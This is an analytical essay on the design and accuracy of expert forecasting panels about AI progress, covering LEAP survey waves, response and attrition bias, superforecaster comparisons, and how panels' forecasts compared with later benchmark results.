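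Experts within the same profession disagreed widely. In Wave 2, experts estimated the probability that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. The median estimate was 60%, but a quarter of the experts said 30% or less and another quarter said 81% or more.

Many individual experts were also unsure of their own forecasts. LEAP often asks for three numbers: a middle estimate, a low one that the expert thinks has a 25% chance of being too high, and a high one with a 25% chance of being too low. Murphy and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each expert's numbers, combined the distributions and split the total variance into two parts:

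total variance = average variance of each expert's own distribution + variance of the experts' averages

Suppose two experts' distributions both have a standard deviation of 10, but one has an average of 10 and the other an average of 30. The average variance of the two distributions is 100. The experts' averages are each 10 points from their midpoint, so the variance of those averages is also 100, and uncertainty and disagreement each account for half of the total. Across all such questions in LEAP, 49% of the variation came from experts' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them.

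Even a large gap between professions would explain little of that disagreement. If the policy researchers really averaged 20 points more than everyone else, and individual answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, the gap would explain only about 15% of the variance between people.

For a small panel, the choice of individuals usually matters more than the exact balance of professions. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the average of ten randomly chosen experts has a standard error of about 8 points. Reweighting the professions in the earlier example changed the result by only 2 points.

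LEAP may have missed real differences between the professions. With two groups of 60 people and a standard deviation of 25 points in each, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 13 points but would usually miss a gap of 5. Even a 13-point gap would hardly change LEAP's overall result, since moving a tenth of the weight from one group to the other would change the average by only 1.3 points. But it could matter to someone who asks only one profession.

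The labels can also hide differences within a profession. Only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Murphy and colleagues rightly say that their data don't support the popular idea that people at AI companies are more optimistic, but the data are weaker evidence about staff at the leading companies than about the industry as a whole. The heads of those companies have publicly predicted much faster progress than LEAP's median expert does.

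### Economists and AI specialists on the economy

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about growth and employment in the United States. The median respondent in every group expected the economy to grow by 2.5% a year, above the official and private-sector baseline forecasts of 1.7% to 2.0%. Forecasts varied much more within groups than between them.

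Karger and colleagues also asked for growth forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and for the probability of each scenario. These answers help show why people disagree. The following invented forecasts assume growth of 2% unless AI progress is rapid.

| Expert | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if progress is rapid | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 3% | 2.2% |
| B | 20% | 8% | 3.2% |
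| C | 10% | 5% | 2.3% |
| D | 30% | 5% | 2.9% |

Experts can disagree about long-run economic outcomes because they disagree about how likely highly capable AI is, or about what it would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement was about the economic effects. Adding more AI researchers to a panel might improve its estimate of how fast AI will advance, but it probably wouldn't settle the main dispute.

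The groups differed more when asked what governments should do. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining programmes for workers, but only 37.4% supported a universal basic income and 13.7% a job guarantee. The public supported both targeted programmes and these broader measures. The mix of a panel may therefore matter much more for policy advice than for forecasts.

This study supports LEAP's finding, but it isn't fully independent of LEAP. Several of the same researchers worked on both, and the two studies recruited from similar kinds of institution.

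A panel's forecast can also depend on where its members come from, even when they share a profession. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey of AI researchers, respondents from Asia gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task within 30 years, while those from North America gave the same chance within 74 years. By the rule above, moving a tenth of the weight from one region to the other would shift the date by very roughly four years.

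### Superforecasters and the public

In LEAP's first three waves, superforecasters and experts gave statistically indistinguishable answers in 69% of the forecasts about AI progress. Superforecasters expected less progress in 26% and more in 4%. Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen expert expects more progress than a randomly chosen superforecaster about 55% of the time, slightly above the 50% we would see if the two groups' forecasts did not differ.

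On some questions the gap was much wider. The table gives each group's median answer to questions from six of the waves.

| Wave | Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (summer 2025) | Share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars in 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| 2 (summer 2025) | Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that will come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
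| 4 (late 2025) | Capacity of the world's largest data centres by the end of 2030, in gigawatts | 92 | 86 | 83 |
| 5 (published February 2026) | Year when AI beats the superforecasters' score on a forecasting benchmark | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |
| 8 (spring 2026) | Year when AI can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| 9 (May and June 2026) | Chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |

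After Wave 4, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* repeated that experts usually expect more progress than superforecasters when the two groups disagree. By Wave 8, however, superforecasters gave earlier median dates than experts for the software tasks and for artificial general intelligence (2047 compared with 2050). The questions change from wave to wave, so the table doesn't show how much of this shift came from forecasters changing their minds.

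Groups' forecasts can also differ because one group knows more about the test. The Wave 5 question concerned ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with a score superforecasters achieved in 2024. In its blog post, the institute called superforecasters the "most bullish" group on automated forecasting. Good Judgment, which maintains the list of superforecasters and helped LEAP recruit them, objected.

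Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* accepts the 2028 date but says the post left out important context from the full report. Many respondents thought the benchmark gave AI an advantage because it includes many questions about weather, sport and financial data, where access to data helps more than judgement. New AI systems also take the test every two weeks, so one might eventually pass by luck. A superforecaster could therefore predict an early win for AI without thinking that AI would soon be the better forecaster.

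The complaint is fair, even though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in this argument. The blog post said that people debated the milestone's significance but didn't explain why. When one group's median stands out, an organiser should read that group's written reasons before calling it optimistic or pessimistic.

In 71% of the forecasts in the first three waves, the public expected slower progress than the experts did. The public would dominate any result that counted everybody equally, because it made up 1,022 of the 1,357 people who answered Wave 2. The last row of the table comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which defines a major harm event as one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. If we treat those medians as averages and weight them by the number of people in each Wave 2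 group, pooling everyone gives a probability of 42%, even though experts and superforecasters thought such an event more likely than not.

### Who declines to answer

Most people on LEAP's recruitment lists never joined its panel. The table shows how many people on each list completed at least one survey.

| List | People on the list | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
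| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Total | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

AI Impacts had a response rate of about 15% in its 2023 survey, which asked for a single response and not a monthly commitment.

A low response rate doesn't bias a result if the people who decline have the same views as those who accept. The size of the bias is:

error = share who declined × gap between those who answered and those who declined

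If 93% of the people invited decline, and their average forecast would have differed from the panel's by 10 points, the panel's average would be 9.3 points away from the average of the whole list. The organiser can't measure this gap, because nobody knows what the people who declined would have said. Asking more people from the same list doesn't help if the same kinds of people keep declining.

The organiser can at least compare the known characteristics of respondents and invitees. Murphy and colleagues found that LEAP's two groups had similar levels of experience but differed clearly in two ways. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, made up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents. This broad category included anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of invitees but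 only 8% of respondents.

LEAP corrects for such differences by *raking*, a standard method in opinion polls. The organiser adjusts the panellists' weights until the panel matches the invitees on one characteristic, such as age, and then does the same for the next. Each adjustment slightly disturbs the earlier ones, so the organiser repeats the cycle until all the characteristics match. In Wave 1, raking reduced the effective altruists' share to 12% and raised the laboratory employees' share to 16%.

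This hardly changed the forecasts. In half of the cases, the experts' median moved by less than 0.1 standard deviations, and the largest shift in any of the three waves was 0.38. By the rule about mix, if effective altruists had given answers 20 points higher than everyone else's, halving their share from 28% to 14% would have lowered an average by only 2.8 points.

Raking can't correct for differences in opinion among people with the same recorded characteristics. If the laboratory employees who expect the fastest progress are too busy to answer, giving more weight to their colleagues won't recover the missing views. Some members also skip questions because they have inside information. They are right to do so, but the panel then loses the answers of the people who know the most about those questions.

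Earlier surveys also show that researchers with certain opinions can be more likely to respond. Murphy and colleagues cite a 2014 survey in which researchers in theoretical AI were more likely both to respond and to worry about AI's effects. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, respondents had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than the researchers who didn't answer, and newer, less-cited researchers tended to expect human-level AI sooner.

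An organiser can offer a random sample of the experts who didn't respond a higher fee to answer two or three questions. The difference between their answers and the panel's gives an estimate of the gap in the formula. If the difference is small, low response is less of a worry.

### Who drops out, and who changes their mind

A panel surveyed repeatedly also loses members. Murphy and colleagues report that the number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between Waves 1 and 2. Other published figures imply a fall of at most 18%, from no more than 339 experts to 277, so the counts may use different definitions.

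Between Waves 2 and 3, the number of completed surveys fell by 1.7% among economists and 7.2% among policy researchers, with the other two professions in between. These losses would have reduced the policy researchers' share of the experts only from 35.0% to 34.2%, which would have changed the pooled result in the worked example above from 27.0% to 26.8%.

Losing experts with particular opinions can distort a forecast more. In the following invented example, 20 of 100 experts leave after the first survey and 20 new ones replace them.

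| Members | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| 80 returning experts | 50% | 50% |
| 20 experts who left | 20% | – |
| 20 new experts | – | 60% |
| Whole panel | 44% | 52% |

The panel's average rises by 8 points although none of the returning experts has changed their mind. The organiser can separate the causes with this formula:

change in the panel's average = change among returning members + share of newcomers × (newcomers' average − returning members' average in the second survey) − share of leavers × (leavers' average − returning members' average in the first survey)

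In the example, the rise is 0 + 0.2 × (60 − 50) − 0.2 × (20 − 50) = 8 points. The newcomers account for 2 of those points, and the departures account for 6. Something similar happened in the OECD's numeracy studies, where several optimists left between rounds and AI's abilities appeared to decline.

Interviewing the same people repeatedly lets researchers measure change in each individual (Hillygus and Snell, 2017). LEAP did this in spring 2026 by repeating a question from its first wave about AI's impact on society by 2040. On the question's scale, 7 stands for a "technology of the decade" (such as credit cards), 8 for a technology of the century (such as electricity), and 9 for a technology of the millennium (such as agriculture).

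The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of people who took part both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

| Group | Average in summer 2025 | Average in spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Because these are the same people, a change in membership can't explain the rise. The superforecasters changed their forecasts by about twice as much as the experts did, which halved the gap between the two groups. Although the average changes were small, 15% of participants raised their forecasts by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level.

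The 264 are about two-thirds of the experts and superforecasters who took part in the first three waves. Those who left might have changed their minds differently from those who stayed. Unlike people who never accept an invitation, though, they gave first answers, which the organiser can compare with the first answers of the members who stayed. A large difference would be a sign that the remaining panel no longer represents the original one.

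Taking part in a panel may change people's views. LEAP's members can see how their forecasts compare with other people's, and some may move towards the group for that reason. To check this, an organiser can recruit a small group of new experts in each round, in the same way as the original members, and ask them the same question. If the newcomers give similar answers to the returning members, being on the panel probably hasn't had much effect.

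### When the question is about the panel

The mix of experts matters in a different way when they have to predict the panel's own answers, as in the LEAP question about the speed of AI progress, which the institute at first misreported. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" progress in 2030, which isn't the same as giving rapid progress a 23% chance.

The blogger titotal shows in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the probability an expert gives a scenario can differ widely from the share of the panel the expert should expect to choose it. To adapt one of titotal's examples, suppose an expert sees a 23% chance of rapid progress, and thinks that 90% of the panel would recognise rapid progress if it happened and 20% would report it even if it hadn't. The expert should then predict that 36% of the panel will choose "rapid" (0.23 × 90 +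 0.77 × 20). At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, so the published average probably mixes answers to different questions.

The institute defended asking about the panel's future verdict on the grounds that it allows forecasts to be scored. Anyone will be able to count the panel's votes in 2030, even if people still disagree about how fast AI progressed. But the result also depends on who is on the panel in 2030 and how LEAP weights their votes.

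The weight given to each profession matters most when a forecast depends on a majority. In Wave 8, LEAP asked when more than half of its panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Suppose that one day 60% of the policy researchers agree, and 45% of each other profession do. With as many members from each profession as in Wave 2, 50.3% of the panel would agree if every expert counted equally. If every profession counted equally, the figure would be 48.8%, which is not a majority.

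The more direct approach, which titotal recommends, is to ask experts for their own probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress, as Karger and colleagues did in their study of the economy. An organiser who also wants a question that can be scored can add one about the panel's future verdict. That question should state in advance which members will vote and how much each group's votes will count.

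## Checking panels against what AI then did

Experts can agree and still all be wrong, and nobody can tell until AI systems have attempted the tasks the experts were judging. This has now happened for several panels, most of which underestimated AI.

### Sixteen science questions

In 2023 the OECD compared experts' 2022 ratings of 16 PISA science questions with the answers of GPT-3.5, which solved 12 of them. If a mean rating above 50% counts as a Yes, the experts' ratings matched GPT-3.5's results on 13 questions.

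| Experts' mean rating | GPT-3.5 solved it | GPT-3.5 failed |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% (Yes) | 11 | 2 |
| Below 50% (No) | 1 | 2 |

Sixteen questions are too few to support the OECD's conclusion that experts, although often uncertain, can correctly assess what current AI can do. Answering Yes every time would have matched GPT-3.5's results on 12 of them. Two of the experts' three No verdicts were on questions that GPT-3.5 failed, but three Nos placed at random would catch at least two of its four failures about 14% of the time.

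The comparison is also limited because the OECD asked the experts what a team could achieve with the best existing techniques, not what GPT-3.5 could do. A failure by GPT-3.5 therefore doesn't prove that a Yes was wrong or a No was right. Only the 12 questions that GPT-3.5 solved can test the experts' answers, and the experts said Yes to 11 of them. Saying Yes every time would have given a perfect score on those 12, so the comparison could show that experts were too pessimistic but not that they were too optimistic.

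All three mismatches were on questions the experts were unsure about. The solvable question they got wrong had a mean rating of 47%, and the two questions they judged solvable but GPT-3.5 failed had means of 55% and 62%.

### The prediction that AI would master the adult tests by 2026

The 11 computer scientists on the December 2021 panel also predicted, by majority vote, that AI would be able to solve all of the adult literacy and numeracy tests in 2026. The four mathematics specialists, who gave one rating for the whole numeracy test, expected the same result on that test. Three members of the 2016 panel had also made forecasts for 2026, and the OECD reports that their forecasts were lower.

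| Share of items AI would solve in 2026 | Three experts, asked in 2016 | 11 experts, asked in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Literacy, Level 3 | 91% | 100% |
| Literacy, Level 4 and above | 80% | 100% |
| Numeracy, Level 3 | 86% | 100% |
| Numeracy, Level 4 and above | 40% | 100% |

The 40% figure is lower than the 75% that the full 2016 panel gave to the AI of its own time because only three of the eleven members made forecasts. Those three didn't expect AI to get worse, but they had rated it lowest on numeracy in the first place.

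No one seems to have published a test of a 2026 system on the full set of PIAAC items, so the prediction can't be scored exactly. The nearest evidence comes from PISA. The OECD's *Putting AI to the test* found in 2023 that two versions of GPT already did better than the average 15-year-old in reading and science, and that AI was improving quickly in mathematics. *PISA-Bench* (2025) has since turned PISA examples into a test for models that read images as well as text. It includes spatial, geometric and graph questions that resemble the items the OECD's experts disagreed on most.

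AI has also made rapid progress on much harder mathematics. FrontierMath is a benchmark of extremely difficult problems whose answers a computer can check. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best AI score on it had reached 94% by September 2026. A system that can do this will have no trouble multiplying a salesperson's miles by a rate, but it might still misread a map or miscount the bottles in a picture.

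The experts of 2021 were probably right that AI would be able to do nearly all of these items. Whether it can do the entire test depends on whether that means answering every item correctly in one sitting. A system that gets each of the 113 items right 99% of the time, with independent errors, has only a 32% chance of doing so. The majority vote didn't reflect this because the experts voted on one item at a time. The OECD owns the test and could find out at little cost by giving it to a current system.

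### A tournament from 2022

In 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened.

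| AI result | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

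Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts considered each of these results about 2.8 times as likely, on average, as the superforecasters did. All four results reflect the same general improvement in language models, so together they may favour the experts' forecasts by little more than a single question would, at about 3 to 1. If the results were independent evidence, multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1.

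Sarma and colleagues describe a similar outcome in an earlier contest, in which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. AI experts underestimated progress, and superforecasters underestimated it most. The best-calibrated forecasts came from Steinhardt and from users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

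Experts may have been more accurate about AI because they were more optimistic, rather than because they understand AI better. They were also more optimistic on the tournament's climate questions, where it made them less accurate.

| Climate technology in 2024 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
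| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

People who specialise in a technology may simply expect it to advance quickly. This would make their forecasts more accurate for AI in the 2020s but less accurate for carbon capture. Two climate questions can't establish this, but an organiser shouldn't assume that the experts' lead on AI came from superior knowledge alone.

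Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual. For a varied set of questions, combining several people's forecasts therefore mattered much more than whether those people were experts or superforecasters.

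Even so, individual forecasters didn't beat a formula that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median forecasts may have done slightly better than the no-change formula, but not the trend formula. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple formulas predict both well. An organiser can still calculate a trend forecast for every question in advance, and a panel that can't improve on it isn't adding information about that question.

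A good record on these questions is also weak evidence of who will be right in the long run. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100, so giving more weight to the accurate forecasters would have barely changed the long-run results.

### LEAP's forecasts about AI since 2025

LEAP, the institute's monthly panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, has made forecasts for several measures on which AI has since improved quickly. Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, published a comparison of forecasts and results in October 2026. Todd's own forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, were far too low, even though the first was higher than most people's and the second was well above the average of every group.

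| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon | Medians for the end of 2026: experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 |

The evaluation organisation METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of software task the system can complete with 80% success, based on how long the task takes a human expert. When LEAP's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model doubled it three days before the survey closed. The public's median forecast for the end of the year had already come true, and the other two groups' forecasts would be right only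 if progress almost stopped for more than seven months.

A group's median forecast can leave out a substantial minority who expect much faster progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports low median forecasts for the hardest LiveCodeBench Pro problems, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030.

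Todd gives two reasons for the low forecasts. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, so Todd's estimates often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that an early rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%. Somebody who expects gains to stay at two points a year will fall further behind each year. Many people can make the same two mistakes because they all see the same charts.

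A different group forecast FrontierMath scores more accurately. The website AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly through its newsletter and social media. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Most LEAP members, answering months later, expected a score below 32% at the end of 2026.

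The AI Digest group was unusual. Half of its members expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Those who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest, so optimism doesn't seem to explain how well the group did. Perhaps following AI closely helped, but the survey can't show this because the organisers didn't choose participants at random and had no comparison group.

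Superforecasters aren't always the most cautious, either. Of LEAP's three groups, they gave the earliest date (2028) for AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The best AI systems had probably matched that score by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute thinks the results fit parity better than a clear AI lead, so AI may not have beaten the score yet. But all three groups seem to have expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were the closest.

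### Nearly three decades early in mathematics

In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, about the equations for fluid flow, although formal validation could take several years. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

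If the solution holds, the median forecast of 2054 was about 28 years too late. That median still left some chance for 2026. If the chance of success were the same every year, a 50% chance by 2054 would imply about a 4% chance by September 2026, and outcomes with a 4% chance should occasionally happen. But bad luck is a less convincing explanation given the hundreds of other solutions, which show that AI had improved at mathematics generally.

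Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's second LEAP wave gave a 60% chance by 2040, which seemed much more optimistic, although that question also counted substantial help from AI. If the chance is the same each year, that implies only about 6% within the first year. Both panels' headline figures are compatible with success by 2026 being very unlikely, even though they look very different.

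Todd had given a 7% chance by December 2027. Few people predicted the breakthrough, but Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, did so in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". It now looks much better than that, but one success isn't much evidence of skill, because many prominent people make predictions about AI and a few will be right by luck. An organiser who wants to recruit people with foresight should look for a record over many questions.

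### More members or a different group

Enlarging a panel doesn't reduce the errors its members share. The tournament's superforecasters gave the four AI results an average probability of 9.7%. Another 89 superforecasters with similar views would have made that average more stable but no closer to the truth. Adding the experts as a second group with equal weight would have raised the average to about 17%.

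The same change would have made the hydrogen forecast worse. The midpoint of the two medians is $4.00, which is $3.50 below the actual cost, while the superforecasters' median was $3.00 below. Adding a group helps only if that group makes smaller errors on the kind of question being asked, or errs in the opposite direction.

When every group's forecast is too low, no weighting of the groups can produce a forecast above the highest group's, which was only 24.6% for the AI results. To do better, a panel needs members whose forecasts would be too high. Todd's comparison suggests that AI company leaders were such forecasters, since what they predicted would happen in six months typically took six to 18 months. They also profit from high expectations, so an organiser may prefer independent people who share their views.

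Another remedy is to correct the panel's answers using its own record. Suppose a panel forecasts 20 benchmark scores and, for each one, gives a high estimate that it thinks the result has a 25% chance of exceeding. About five results should then exceed those estimates. If 14 do, the panel has been too cautious, and its next estimates probably need raising. The organiser should apply this correction only to similar questions, because one learnt from AI benchmarks would have made the climate forecasts even worse.

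### Do fast-moving benchmarks favour optimists?

These results come partly from measures on which AI advanced unusually quickly. Researchers build new benchmarks to be hard for current systems, and companies then work to raise their systems' scores. Forecasters who always expect rapid progress will do well on questions about these benchmarks, even if they know nothing about AI's effects elsewhere.

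Questions about dates create a further bias when the forecasts are checked early. If experts expect ten milestones in 2035, and five arrive in 2026 and five in 2044, each forecast is off by nine years, but the errors average to zero. Anybody who checks at the end of 2026 will see only the five milestones that came early and conclude that experts always expect progress to be too slow. This bias may affect any early check of the 2054 forecast for mathematics. It does not affect questions about a score on a fixed date, such as those for FrontierMath, because they can be checked on that date whether progress is fast or slow.

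The AI Digest survey asked about benchmarks and other topics at fixed dates. Epoch AI compared the median answers with the results at the end of 2025.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
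| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

This group was optimistic, but its forecasts for most of the benchmarks weren't too high, and it underestimated revenue by almost half. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple within a year. It grew to about 4.8 times the survey's starting figure, although that figure was also out of date. The group overestimated how much AI would improve at fixing software and how concerned the public would be.

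LEAP's members underestimated AI adoption as well as progress on benchmarks. According to Todd, most expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd reports that there have been none. Someone who had seen the FrontierMath results in advance and predicted an economic boom by 2026 would have been wrong. These questions don't yet show which group forecasts the economy best, because nearly everyone gave the same answer.

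So the objection is partly right. The evidence supports including people who follow AI closely on panels about what AI will be able to do and how quickly companies will earn money from it. It doesn't justify trusting the same people about wages or unemployment. To compare groups fairly, an organiser should choose the questions before anyone knows the results, set fixed dates, and score capability, adoption and economic effects separately.

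### Experts as interpreters of test results

The OECD now relies less on experts' ratings of test items. Its AI Capability Indicators, released in a trial version in June 2025, are nine scales for areas such as language, creativity and problem solving. Each scale has five levels, the highest for AI that can reproduce all the human abilities in that area. The OECD based the levels on benchmark results, which 30 AI researchers, psychologists, labour economists and assessment specialists linked to human abilities. Another 25 researchers reviewed the scales.

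This improves on asking experts to imagine a system, because anyone who disputes a rating on the new scales can look up the benchmark behind it and run a newer system on that benchmark.

The experts still have to decide what a test result means. The first ratings covered systems released up to the end of 2024 and left out the new "reasoning" models, which the OECD planned to rate in an update in early 2026. Large language models received Level 3 for language but only Level 1 for problem solving, because they made things up and failed when tasks changed slightly. Older systems that follow logical rules received Level 2. Language models have since come close to a perfect score on FrontierMath. One expert might raise the problem-solving rating because of this, while another might argue, whatever the score, that mathematics has clear rules and checkable answers, unlike most problems people face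 at work.

Experts also have to decide how reliable a system must be to reach a level. If it completes 90% of the Level 3 tasks and 40% of the Level 4 tasks, its rating depends on where they set the threshold. They have to judge whether a company has trained its model for a particular benchmark, because a high score may then not carry over to similar work. Where there are few tests, they still have to rely on their own judgment.

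All these judgements can go wrong in the ways the earlier panels did. If most of the 30 experts overestimate how well a benchmark measures reasoning, careful testing will only produce more precise scores on the wrong thing. The OECD could have members assign levels separately before they confer, and publish how often those levels match. It could also ask them to predict how a system at a given level will do on tasks its developers have never seen, and then test the system on them. If a Level 3 system keeps failing work that the scale describes as Level 3, the experts need to revise the scale.
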